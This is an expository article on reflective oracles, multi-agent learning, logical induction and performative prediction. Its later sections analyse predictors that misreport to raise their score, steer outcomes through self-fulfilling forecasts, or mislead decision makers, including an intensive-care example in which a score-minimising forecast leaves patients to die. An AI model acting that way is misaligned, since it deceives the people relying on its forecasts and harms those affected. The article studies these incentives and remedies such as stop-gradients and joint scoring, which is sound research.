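Any program with access to the oracle can approximate these probabilities to any precision by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and so can the players. The forecast of 1/3 is still correct if both players have it, but neither can tell from it how the next round will go.

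### From equilibria to oracles

Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues' elementary proof that reflective oracles exist for finite sets of queries derives the oracle's answers from the equilibria of a game. For each query (M, p), the game has a main player whose probability of playing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. Playing 0 earns this player p, and playing 1 earns, on average, the probability that M returns 1. At an equilibrium, the main player plays 1 if that probability is above p and 0 if it is below, as a reflective oracle must.

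M may need several independent answers to the same query, so each main player also has copies, which must play 1 with the same probability as the main player. To ensure this, each copy plays a variant of matching pennies against an auxiliary player. The copy wins if they make the same choice. The auxiliary player wins if it plays 0 while the copy plays 1 and the main player plays 0, or if it plays 1 while the copy plays 0 and the main player plays 1. If the copy played 1 more often than the main player, the auxiliary player would do best to always play 0. The copy would then also always play 0, which contradicts the assumption that it plays 1 more often than the main player. By the same argument, the copy can't play 1 less often than the main player.

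The program that returns 1 − O(M, 1/2) becomes a game with three players. The main player earns 1/2 for playing 0. It earns 1 for playing 1 if its copy plays 0, and nothing otherwise. If both play 1 with probability s, playing 1 earns 1 − s on average, so the only equilibrium is s = 1/2. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find a reflective oracle's answers to such a set of queries.

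### The grain of truth problem

These agents have one another's programs, but players usually have to learn how their opponents behave. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in infinitely repeated games, where a strategy is a rule for choosing an action after every possible history. They proved that play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the players' priors contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies that the others really use.

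The condition is hard to meet because the opponents are also Bayesian players choosing their best responses. We need a class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the class possible.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Their class of strategies contains, for every t, the strategy of cooperating until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defecting forever. It also contains the version with no set round t, which defects only after the opponent has. A player who is sure that the opponent uses one of these strategies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect first. This best response is also in the class. But according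 to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the class no longer contains the best responses.

Adding the missing best responses doesn't necessarily help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that if player 2 starts to consider player 1's best response possible, player 2's beliefs change, and its own best response may change too. Player 1 must then consider this new strategy possible, which may change player 1's best response again, and so on. The class of all strategies would include every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability.

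Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution in 2016, using the class of everything that programs can compute with a fixed reflective oracle. A player's opponents and the rules of the game form a single environment. If programs with access to the oracle can compute each part, then such a program can also compute the whole environment. The Bayesian mixture of the environments in the class is itself in the class, as it was for a single predictor. The remaining step is to show that the class also contains a best response to the mixture.

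To find one, a program can estimate the value of each action by looking further and further ahead, because later rewards count for less. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, everything after the first 44 rewards makes up less than 1% of the total weight. The program can compare the actions with a single oracle query, as in matching pennies. If it instead refined its estimates until one action was clearly better, it would never finish when the actions were equally good.

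Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, later wrote that it had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. They supplied the proof for repeated games with known, computable payoffs. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up playing heads about half the time. Strategies in the class can get their randomness from the oracle. The result is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic strategy at least as good as any random one, but that strategy need not be in the class.

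### Two impossibility results

Earlier results had suggested that no large class could work. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in repeated games such as matching pennies, no class of strategies meets all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- The class remains the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
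- Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that their class violates the condition about deterministic strategies. They number all the programs that can use the oracle, then define a new strategy. In round t, it uses the oracle to determine whether program t is more likely to play heads or tails after the history so far, and plays the less likely one. If program t is a deterministic strategy, it takes an action in round t that the new strategy never takes. So no deterministic strategy in the class can satisfy Nachbar's condition for the new strategy.

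Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other if we add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good, and the random amounts almost surely break any tie. If the players don't randomise, either they mispredict each other or they miss chances to exploit an opponent they can predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs. This removes the contradiction with Foster and Young's result, because programs can compute only countably many numbers, and a number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost certainly not one of them. They add that the oracle can create exact ties, because it determines how to complete programs that sometimes run forever, and these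 completions affect the players' beliefs.

All the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to justify for people. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture.

### Games the players have to discover

If the players don't know which game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example from the 2016 paper, the matcher in a game of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other player always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by switching strategies. But each has a prior that gives a very high probability to earning nothing ever again after any departure from its current strategy, so neither switches. Both priors give the truth a positive probability, and the players correctly predict what will happen if they carry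 on, but they never find out what would happen if they did something else.

*Thompson sampling* solves this by making players explore. Each player draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1 in any computable game. The players need not know the rules at the start, or even that other players exist.

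The 2016 paper stated this result for two kinds of action, and the later paper extends it to larger sets of actions and observations. Wyeth and colleagues also found that their proof needs prior weights that add up to exactly 1. Solomonoff's weights can add up to less than 1, so a player who draws an environment using them might draw none.

The players learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to a move that nobody ever makes. But players who already know one another's strategies can reach an equilibrium in which everyone would respond optimally even to such moves.

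### The reflective universal inductor

All these players keep their own strategy separate from the world they predict. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Meulemans and colleagues proposed agents that drop this separation. Such an agent has a single mixture of *universes*. Each universe is a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, so the agent predicts its own behaviour the same way it predicts everything else.

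For the agent to have a grain of truth, some of these universes must contain agents that use the same mixture. The *reflective universal inductor* is a mixture with this property. Its oracle takes a history h, a bit b and a threshold p, and answers whether the mixture gives b a probability above p as the next bit after h. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random if the probability equals p. The definition is also circular in a similar way, since the mixture consists of programs that can consult this oracle.

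| | Reflective oracle | Oracle of the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of its answers | Every program that uses the oracle | The forecasts of one mixture |
| Oracle calls a program may make | No limit | A limit for each output bit, set before the calls begin |
| Probability that a program runs forever | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs | It remains missing from the forecast |
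| Planning | Unlimited horizon | A fixed number of steps ahead |

The existence proof relies on the limit on calls, which ensures that a small change in the oracle's answers changes the mixture's forecasts only slightly. Without it, a program could repeat a query until it got a 1, and a slight change in the answers could make the forecasts jump. We assign to each possible oracle the set of answers that would be correct for the mixture it produces. These sets are convex, and because the forecasts are continuous, the graph of this assignment is closed. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, also used to prove that reflective oracles exist, then gives an oracle whose answers are correct about its own mixture.

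The limit also prevents an agent from planning over an infinite future, because the number of calls is bounded. Meulemans and colleagues present their oracle as an alternative to reflective oracles, with different advantages, and leave combining the two to future work.

### Actions as evidence about similar agents

An agent that predicts its own actions can learn something from them. Suppose two identical copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by its effects. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, so each gains by defecting, and both end up with 1. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents reason this way, which is why they reach Nash equilibria.

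*Evidential decision theory* instead evaluates each action by the payoff the agent expects given that it takes that action. If the agent believes the other player will make the same choice with probability r, it expects 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r from defecting. Cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. For identical deterministic copies, r is 1, so both cooperate and each get 3.

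Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning for their agents partly because it opens new routes to cooperation, and partly because current AI prediction models also estimate what follows given an action. The copies can cooperate because of this choice, not because of the new oracle, since Meulemans and colleagues also build such agents with ordinary reflective oracles.

One player's action can be evidence about the other's even if the players are not exact copies and don't have each other's code. A program can describe one agent and use the description twice, so a universe with two similar agents often has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents. Solomonoff's weights are larger for shorter programs, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that under these weights an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The amount depends on the prior and the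 history, and may be too small to make cooperation worthwhile.

They also prove that if the agents have a grain of truth, they converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including those about how similar the other agents are to it. Reaching an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires further conditions. For example, an agent that always defects may learn to predict correctly that the other player will defect too. Because it never cooperates, it gets no data on what the other player would do if it did, so its estimate of r for rounds where it cooperates still depends on its prior.

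## Which of these predictors can be computed

Most of the players that learn to predict one another rely on a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. But some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can make guesses that converge to the oracle's answers.

### Why no program can compute a reflective oracle

No program can take an arbitrary query and compute, to within 1/3, the probability that a given reflective oracle answers 1. If one could, we could write a machine T that uses it to compute the oracle's probability of answering 1 to the query (T, 1/2), then returns 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T flips no coins and always halts, so its probability of returning 1 is either 0 or 1. The oracle must therefore always give the same answer to this query, and an estimate to within 1/3 is enough to determine which. But T returns the opposite of that answer,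 so the oracle is wrong about T, which is a contradiction. The program that returns 1 − O(M, 1/2) causes no such contradiction, because it receives one random answer rather than the probability of that answer.

No program can imitate the oracle by giving random answers with the right probabilities, either. If one existed, we could run it on longer and longer sequences of coin flips and add up the probabilities of the sequences on which it answers 1. Once the total probability of the unfinished runs fell below 1/3, we would have the estimate that T needs.

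### A search through tables

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows how to approximate a reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to machines with more than two outputs. The method lists all possible queries in a fixed order. A table of level k gives each of the first k queries a probability that the oracle answers 1, rounded to a multiple of 2^−k.

To test a table, the search runs each machine in those k queries for at most k steps and uses the table to answer its calls. If the machine asks about a query that isn't in the table, the run stops. If the table's entry is x, the machine receives a 1 with probability x − 2^−k and a 0 with probability 1 − x − 2^−k, and otherwise the run stops. These margins allow for rounding, so the test never overestimates how likely an output is. (The 2016 definition has margins half as large, but its proof needs the full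 2^−k.) A table fails in two cases:

- A machine has already returned 1 with total probability above the threshold p, but the table's entry isn't 1.
- A machine has already returned 0 with total probability above 1 − p, but the entry isn't 0.

If a table of level k passes, the search looks for a table of level k + 1 that also passes. The new table has one more query and a grid twice as fine, and each old entry may move by at most 2^−(k+1). If none passes, the search goes back and tries a different table at an earlier level.

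For example, let the first query on the list be (M, 1/2), where M returns 1 − O(M, 1/2). With an entry of x at level k, the test gives a lower bound of 1 − x − 2^−k on the probability that M returns 1. If x is below 1/2 − 2^−k, this bound is above 1/2, so the entry should have been 1 and the table fails. Entries above 1/2 + 2^−k fail by the symmetric argument. If ten steps are enough for M to finish, only the entries 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 pass at level 10.

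The search can always go deeper, because the fixed-point proof guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, and rounding its probabilities at every level gives an endless chain of tables that pass. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the search can return to a given level only finitely often. After its last return to level k, the entries at that level can move by at most 2^−k in total, so every entry converges. The limits form a reflective oracle because, if a machine returns 1 with probability above p, finitely many steps are enough to show it, and from then on every table that passes has the right entry.

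### Why nobody can tell when the search has settled

Suppose query 50 is whether a certain machine returns 1 with probability above 1/2. The machine runs an ordinary program, without calling the oracle, and returns 1 if that program stops. The search may start with an entry of 0, which can pass the tests at every level up to a million. If the machine then returns 1 at step 1,000,001, every table with that entry fails. The small changes allowed from one level to the next can't turn a 0 into a 1, so the search has to go back almost a million levels. If the program never stops, the entry of 0 may be final. We would have to solve the halting problem to distinguish the two cases in general.

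No program can always determine when an entry has settled to within 1/3, because such a program could compute the oracle well enough for the machine T to contradict it.

An oracle for the halting problem could identify a settled entry. We could ask it whether a program that searches for a later guess more than 0.01 away from the current one would ever stop. If it wouldn't, the current guess is within 0.01 of the limit. But a limit computable reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, T could use it to compute the oracle's answer probabilities and return the opposite answer. So these reflective oracles are weaker than a halting oracle, though no ordinary program can compute them.

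### What the predictors inherit

The reflective version of Solomonoff induction makes limit computable forecasts when built on one of these oracles. Ordinary Solomonoff induction's forecasts are also limit computable, so a predictor can include itself among its hypotheses without becoming harder to compute in this sense. Wyeth and colleagues show that the Thompson sampling strategies that converge to approximate equilibria in unknown games are limit computable. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* also derives limit computable optimal strategies for players who know the game and one another's strategies.

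A real predictor would have to stop the search at some point. A contrary program could then run the same search and do the opposite of what it predicts, as with ordinary Solomonoff induction. The contrary program takes longer to run than the search, so none of the tests in the search could have run it to the end. Players who use the search to predict one another also need to share one oracle, and their tables may disagree if they stop at different times.

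### Finite sets of queries

For a finite set of n queries whose machines ask only about queries in the set and make at most B calls each, a program can skip the search and solve the game with n(2B + 1) players from the elementary existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues.

Two machines can query the oracle about each other. Machine A queries the oracle with (C, 0.6) and returns the answer. Machine C queries it with (A, 0.3) and returns the opposite of the answer. With n = 2 and B = 1, the game has six players. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (A, 0.3), and y the probability that it answers 1 to (C, 0.6). Then A returns 1 with probability y, and C returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

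The main player for A plays 1 with probability x, and earns 0.3 for playing 0 and an average of y for playing 1. The main player for C plays 1 with probability y, and earns 0.6 for playing 0 and an average of 1 − x for playing 1. If y were above 0.3, A's player would always play 1, so x would be 1 and C's player would always play 0. That would make y equal to 0, a contradiction. If y were below 0.3, A's player would always play 0, so x would be 0 and C's player would always play 1, which would make y equal to 1, again a contradiction. So y = 0.3. C's player therefore randomises, which it does only if 1 − x = 0.6, so x = 0.4. The copies play 1 with the same probabilities as their main players, and the auxiliary players each play 1 half the time.

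The answer probabilities can be irrational. For example, the machine that queries the oracle twice about itself, and returns 0 only if both answers are 1, gives a five-player game in which the main player plays 1 with probability 1/√2. A program can still approximate this number to any chosen precision, which no program can do for a complete reflective oracle.

Machine T isn't a counterexample to this method, because the method only covers machines that halt, so T doesn't belong in any such set. To write down the game, the solver has to compute what each machine returns after every possible series of answers. If it runs a machine that runs the solver, neither ever finishes.

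Larger games can take impractically long to solve, and 100 queries with ten calls each produce a game with 2,100 players. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding even approximate Nash equilibria is, in general, as hard as finding approximate fixed points of the kind Brouwer's theorem guarantees. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either problem. Reflective oracles don't avoid this difficulty, because any game with two actions per player and rational payoffs can be turned into queries whose answers give an equilibrium.

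### Logical induction

We can compute a predictor that handles questions about itself if we don't require every forecast to be right. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and revises them every day. The sentences can be about prime numbers, the output of a long computation, or the algorithm's own probabilities.

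"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.4 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 40 cents. A separate process publishes newly proved theorems every day. A *trader* is a program that writes a trading strategy each day, in time polynomial in the day's number. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far, including that day's.

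A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved, so Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's position in every possible *world*, meaning every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. Someone who has bought one share for 40 cents is 60 cents up in some worlds and 40 cents down in others. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount forever while its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

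Many kinds of good reasoning follow from this requirement. For example, if the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could grow rich by selling, since about one digit in ten is a 7. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided no trader can find a better pattern in the digits.

To set the prices for day n, the algorithm combines the first n traders on a list of all traders into one, giving less weight to those further down the list and capping each one's losses. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices exist because, by Brouwer's theorem, there is a fixed point for the rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at $1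 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm only needs fractions close enough to those prices, which it finds by trying one list of prices after another. Over all days, the combined trader gains less than a dollar. If any single trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, so no trader does. Defensive forecasting uses the same idea for one event at a time.

### A sentence about its own price

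For each day n, we can write a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Buyers profit if the price is below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit otherwise. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents would therefore profit at any price. But the amount a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the price, so a trader who buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 cents must make no trade at some price in between.

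Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of these sentences converges to 80 cents, and to p for any other rational threshold p between 0 and 1. The price must become so close to the threshold that no trader can profit from predicting which side it will be on. The share of the sentences that are true also repeatedly comes close to 80%. But each sentence is either true or false, so a price near 80 cents is about 20 cents too low or 80 cents too high, and anyone who computes the day's price exactly can tell which.

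Other theorems cover the market's predictions of its own prices. Suppose an efficient program lists a series of sentences, one for each day, and each day the market also prices the claim that the day's sentence has a price between 60 and 70 cents. Eventually the market gives this claim a probability near 1 when it is true and near 0 when it is false, except when the sentence's price is very close to 60 or 70 cents. A sentence's price today also approaches today's expectation of its price on any later day, so the market doesn't predict that the price will rise or that it will fall.

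A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, its probability for a sentence, conditional on later giving that sentence a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%. The theorem makes the 95% cutoff gradual, because it would fail for paradoxical sentences if the cutoff were sharp. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the inductor's probability for it on some later day is below 50%. If the inductor conditions on that later probability being exactly 50%, it gives the sentence a probability near 0, because the sentence would then be false. If it conditions only on the later probability being extremely close to 50%, it gives the sentence a probability of about 50%.

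### Exact answers and computable prices

| | Reflective oracle | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can compute | Guesses that converge to the oracle's answers | Each day's prices, exactly |
| Guarantee | Correct about every program that uses the oracle | No efficient trader can exploit the prices |
| Program or sentence that contradicts its forecast | Probability of exactly 1/2 | Price approaches the threshold |
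| Time needed | No finite time for the complete oracle | Finite each day, but impractically long |

The logical inductor's running time depends on details that Garrabrant and colleagues leave open, but they accept that their algorithm is impractical. For every list of prices it tries, the algorithm must check the combined trader's gains under all assignments of truth values to the sentences traded. Just 40 sentences have about a trillion such assignments.

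Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can compute, for every provable sentence, a day after which the inductor's price for it stays above any chosen level below $1. If a program could, we could search for a proof of a sentence and, at the same time, for a day after the computed day when its price was too low. A logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that can't be proved, so one of the two searches would always succeed. We could then determine whether any sentence was provable, which no program can do. So although we can compute each day's prices, their limits are only limit computable, like the answers of a reflective oracle.

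### Predicting a stronger predictor

A reflective oracle gives correct answers about any program that uses the same oracle, however long the program runs. A player with access to the oracle can therefore find the probabilities of an opponent's moves, even if the opponent does far more computation. This avoids the problem of how a weak predictor should reason about a strong one. The oracle cannot answer questions about programs that use a stronger oracle.

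Logical induction does better here, because it can learn about computations that are too long to run. Suppose an efficient program generates a sequence of programs, one for each day, and all of them halt. For large n, the inductor gives a probability close to 1 by day n to the claim that program n halts, even if that program would take far longer than n days to finish. If none of the programs halts but nobody can prove this, the inductor never becomes certain of it. But for any computable function f, the probability it gives to program n halting within f(n) steps still approaches 0 as n grows. An inductor based on ordinary arithmetic can also learn to give high probability to the claim that a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, has no proof of a contradiction up to any computable length.

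Critics object that neither construction explains how a predictor with limited time can reason about a stronger one. Suppose a predictor considers every hypothesis of up to 30 bits and runs each for up to a million steps. It needs about 10^15 steps, but a hypothesis that describes the predictor has only a million steps to work out what the predictor will do. The objection applies fully to reflective oracles but less to logical inductors, whose traders can profit from patterns in computations they can't run. But the inductor takes far longer than any of its traders, and the theorems about it don't establish how accurate it will be by a given time.

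Vanessa Kosoy's *optimal predictors* are a response to this problem. For questions drawn from a fixed probability distribution, an optimal predictor is an efficient program whose average squared error no other efficient program can beat by more than a negligible amount. Suppose a stronger program returns 1 on 70% of its inputs, and no efficient program can find any pattern in which inputs those are. Always forecasting 0.7 is optimal, with an average squared error of 0.21, even though a program with enough time could predict every output. The hope is that optimal predictors can do for predictors with limited time what reflective oracles do for predictors with unlimited time. But the definition only sets a standard for the weaker predictor and doesn't provide an algorithm that meets it.

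## The choice between several self-consistent forecasts

More computing power doesn't help a predictor choose between forecasts that would all be correct. In an example from Heitzig, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A confident forecast brings in money and effort that a bleak one would drive away. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct, because announcing any of them makes it the actual probability of success.

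Accuracy is no basis for choosing between these forecasts, because each would be perfectly calibrated if it were given. If a hundred founders in this position received a forecast of 0.1, about ten would succeed, and if they received 0.9, about ninety would. The rule for choosing the forecast therefore also determines how many startups succeed, although the founders only asked for information. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) acknowledges that it is hard to fault a true prediction, but defends the common suspicion of predictions that make themselves true and argues that automation makes the problems with them worse.

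Reflective oracles leave the same choice open. For the program that returns whatever the oracle answers about it, more than one answer is self-consistent. The search through tables that approximates an oracle settles on one answer only because of the order in which it tries the tables. If it tries smaller entries first, the program returns 0.

The forecast that repeated correction reaches depends on where it starts. In Heitzig's reaction function for the founder's case, the slope is about 0.49 at 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9. Forecasts that start below 0.8 therefore move to 0.1, and those that start above it move to 0.9.

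### What a scoring rule rewards

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a number of points that depends on the report p and the outcome y. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes that the probability is q can't expect more points from any other report than from q. It is *strictly proper* if every other report earns less on average. One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, which subtracts the squared error (p − y)². If the true probability is q, the average penalty is

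(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can make the first term zero by reporting q. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it doesn't matter as long as the forecaster has no influence on q. John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* points out.

If the report affects q, the forecaster can also improve its score by making the event more predictable. In the founder's case, the first term is zero for all three self-consistent forecasts. The second is 0.09 for 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8, so the quadratic score rules out 0.8 and leaves 0.1 and 0.9 tied. If we add one point whenever a startup succeeds, the rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster without influence can't affect the bonus. But 0.9 now scores 0.81 on average and 0.1 only 0.01, so the best-scoring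 forecast is the one that makes success likely. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is either the highest or the lowest.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the work of Oesterheld and colleagues as aiming to find high-scoring fixed points, but they consider it undesirable for a forecaster to have any incentive beyond honesty. Their view seems right for a forecaster that advises people, since a high score shows only that the outcome was easy to predict, and people may not want that outcome.

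### Misreporting when only one forecast is self-consistent

A forecaster that maximises its score might not report a self-consistent forecast. If an event has probability f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p when the forecast is p, its only self-consistent forecast is 0.8.

| Report p | True probability q | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.8000 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.90 | 0.8250 | 0.0056 | 0.1444 | 0.1500 |
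| 0.95 | 0.8375 | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.1488 |
| 1.00 | 0.8500 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1500 |

The best report is 0.95, which is 0.1125 too high. Raising the report slightly above 0.8 adds almost no penalty for error, because the square of a small error is tiny, and it moves the event's probability closer to 1.

To see how large the error can be under other rules, let G(p) be the average score of a correct forecast p, and let g be the slope of G. For smooth rules, the average score of a report p when the true probability is q equals G(p) + g(p)(q − p). Substituting f(p) for q and setting the derivative to zero gives

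p − f(p) = f′(p) g(p)/g′(p)

for any best report between 0 and 1. At a self-consistent forecast the left side is zero, so either the report has no influence there or g happens to be zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, if we draw f at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a self-consistent forecast between 0 and 1.

For the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 1/2. If the slope of f always lies between −L and L, the error is at most L|p − 1/2|, which can't exceed L/2. If L is below 1, the best report is also within L/(2 − 2L) of the unique self-consistent forecast. With L = 0.25, these limits are 0.125 and about 0.167. The report of 0.95 has an error of 0.1125 and is 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes. On average, the straight-line distance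 between the best report and the true probabilities, each treated as a list of five numbers, was 0.10.

For yes-or-no events, a different rule can make the error as small as we like. If G grows exponentially, with g(p) = e^(kp), the error is at most L/k. To keep this bound at or below 0.01 when L is 0.25, k must be at least 25. But the penalty for a small misreport is then about 64 times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2, and about 22,000 times as large near 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially in this way, which makes these rules impractical for paying people or training models. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reactions of a given strength.

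*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation, but in a narrower model that includes audits.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

A predictor can learn from its scores without learning to influence them. In Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, the predictor adjusts its report to fit the outcomes but treats their probability as given. As with repeated correction, a report of 0.95 for the event in the table gradually falls to 0.8.

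Machine-learning programmers call this a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating how to adjust a model. Training can settle at p only if p is the best report when the probability f(p) is held constant. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, that means p = f(p). Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game in which one player chooses the report to fit the current belief, and the other updates the belief to fit the report. The game's Nash equilibria are the self-consistent forecasts.

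If the adjustments are small enough and training starts close enough to a self-consistent forecast where the slope of f is below 1, it settles there. In the founder's case, it settles at 0.1 or 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than maximising the score, because the reports are honest and the predictor doesn't optimise its choice between self-consistent forecasts. But a forecast that the predictor reaches by accident can still have terrible consequences, so they think the safest predictors would forecast only things they can't influence.

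The result also depends on the training method. An algorithm that tries many reports and picks the one with the best average score will find 0.95, because each score includes the report's effect on the outcome. Engineers can unintentionally produce the same result by testing several learning algorithms and keeping the one with the highest total score.

Missing data can also mislead a predictor. A lender, for example, learns only whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on these outcomes can undermine the guarantee that a model converges. Even with complete data, a single stable model may not exist if predictions have strong effects, or may be very hard to compute, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

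### The Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, is about a company whose staff wonder whether their powerful prediction machine will make self-fulfilling prophecies. The story started a debate about whether a learner that optimizes only for accuracy would end up making them.

A small asymmetry in how people react can be enough. Suppose the machine predicts each day whether a man will drink coffee or tea, and he drinks whatever it predicts, except that on 1% of the days when it predicts tea he has coffee anyway. After each month, the machine changes how often it predicts coffee to match how often he drank it. If it predicts coffee on a share p of the days, he drinks it on a share

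p + 0.01(1 − p).

The share of coffee starts at 50% and rises to about 82% after 100 updates and to over 99% after 500. The machine has no preference for coffee and never searches for a self-consistent forecast. Each update only corrects a small error, but the man's habits change with the forecasts until he never drinks tea.

Building a predictor without a model of itself would not necessarily prevent this, because the machine in this example needs only a record of what the man drank. Two predictors that each read the other's forecasts could also drift towards a fixed point together, even if neither had any information about itself. The same could happen if somebody repeatedly asked a predictor the same question and told it the previous answer each time.

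People who discussed the story disagreed about whether training would also produce a predictor that deliberately looks for such forecasts. One view was that it would, because forecasts that come true get good scores and training keeps whatever produced them. Another was that a predictor trained on historical records gets no such reward, since its forecasts can't change the past. Both claims can be true, because the first applies to training in which forecasts can affect the outcomes they are scored against. But a predictor trained only on records may still behave unexpectedly when people start acting on its forecasts.

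### Predictors that compete

If forecasts affect events only through somebody's decision, the decision maker can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, but this gives the predictor another incentive to mislead. Suppose the decision maker wants a project to succeed and will choose the action with the higher forecast. Action A would succeed with probability 0.5, and action B with probability 0.25. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker chooses A, and the predictor's average log loss is 1 bit. If the predictor is honest about B but claims that A would succeed with probability only 0.2, the decision maker chooses B, and the average loss falls to about 0.81 bits. The example comes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor lets the decision maker always take the best action. A symmetric rule treats all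 outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify how good each one is.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) avoids this result by using at least two predictors. Each predictor receives its score under an ordinary strictly proper rule, minus the average of the others' scores. If all the predictors make the same forecasts, each gets zero, whatever the decision maker does. Steering the decision towards a more predictable action would raise all their ordinary scores equally, so none would gain.

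Hudson's decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives it. In the example, if one predictor is honest and the other claims 0.2 for A, the decision maker still chooses A. The dishonest predictor then loses about 1.32 bits and the honest one loses 1 bit, so the dishonest predictor's score is about −0.32. If both claim 0.2, the decision maker chooses B and both score zero, but either could gain about 0.32 by giving the honest forecast for A. Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve this with a symmetric rule.

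In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that minimises its squared error reports exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care and 90% of them die, but the average squared error is only 0.13. Any higher forecast would lead to extra care and an average squared error of at least 0.41. A single predictor that gives a forecast for each option would also mislead the hospital, by reporting 90% without extra care and more than 90% with it. Under Hudson's scoring, honest forecasts for both options are an equilibrium, and the patients get the extra care.

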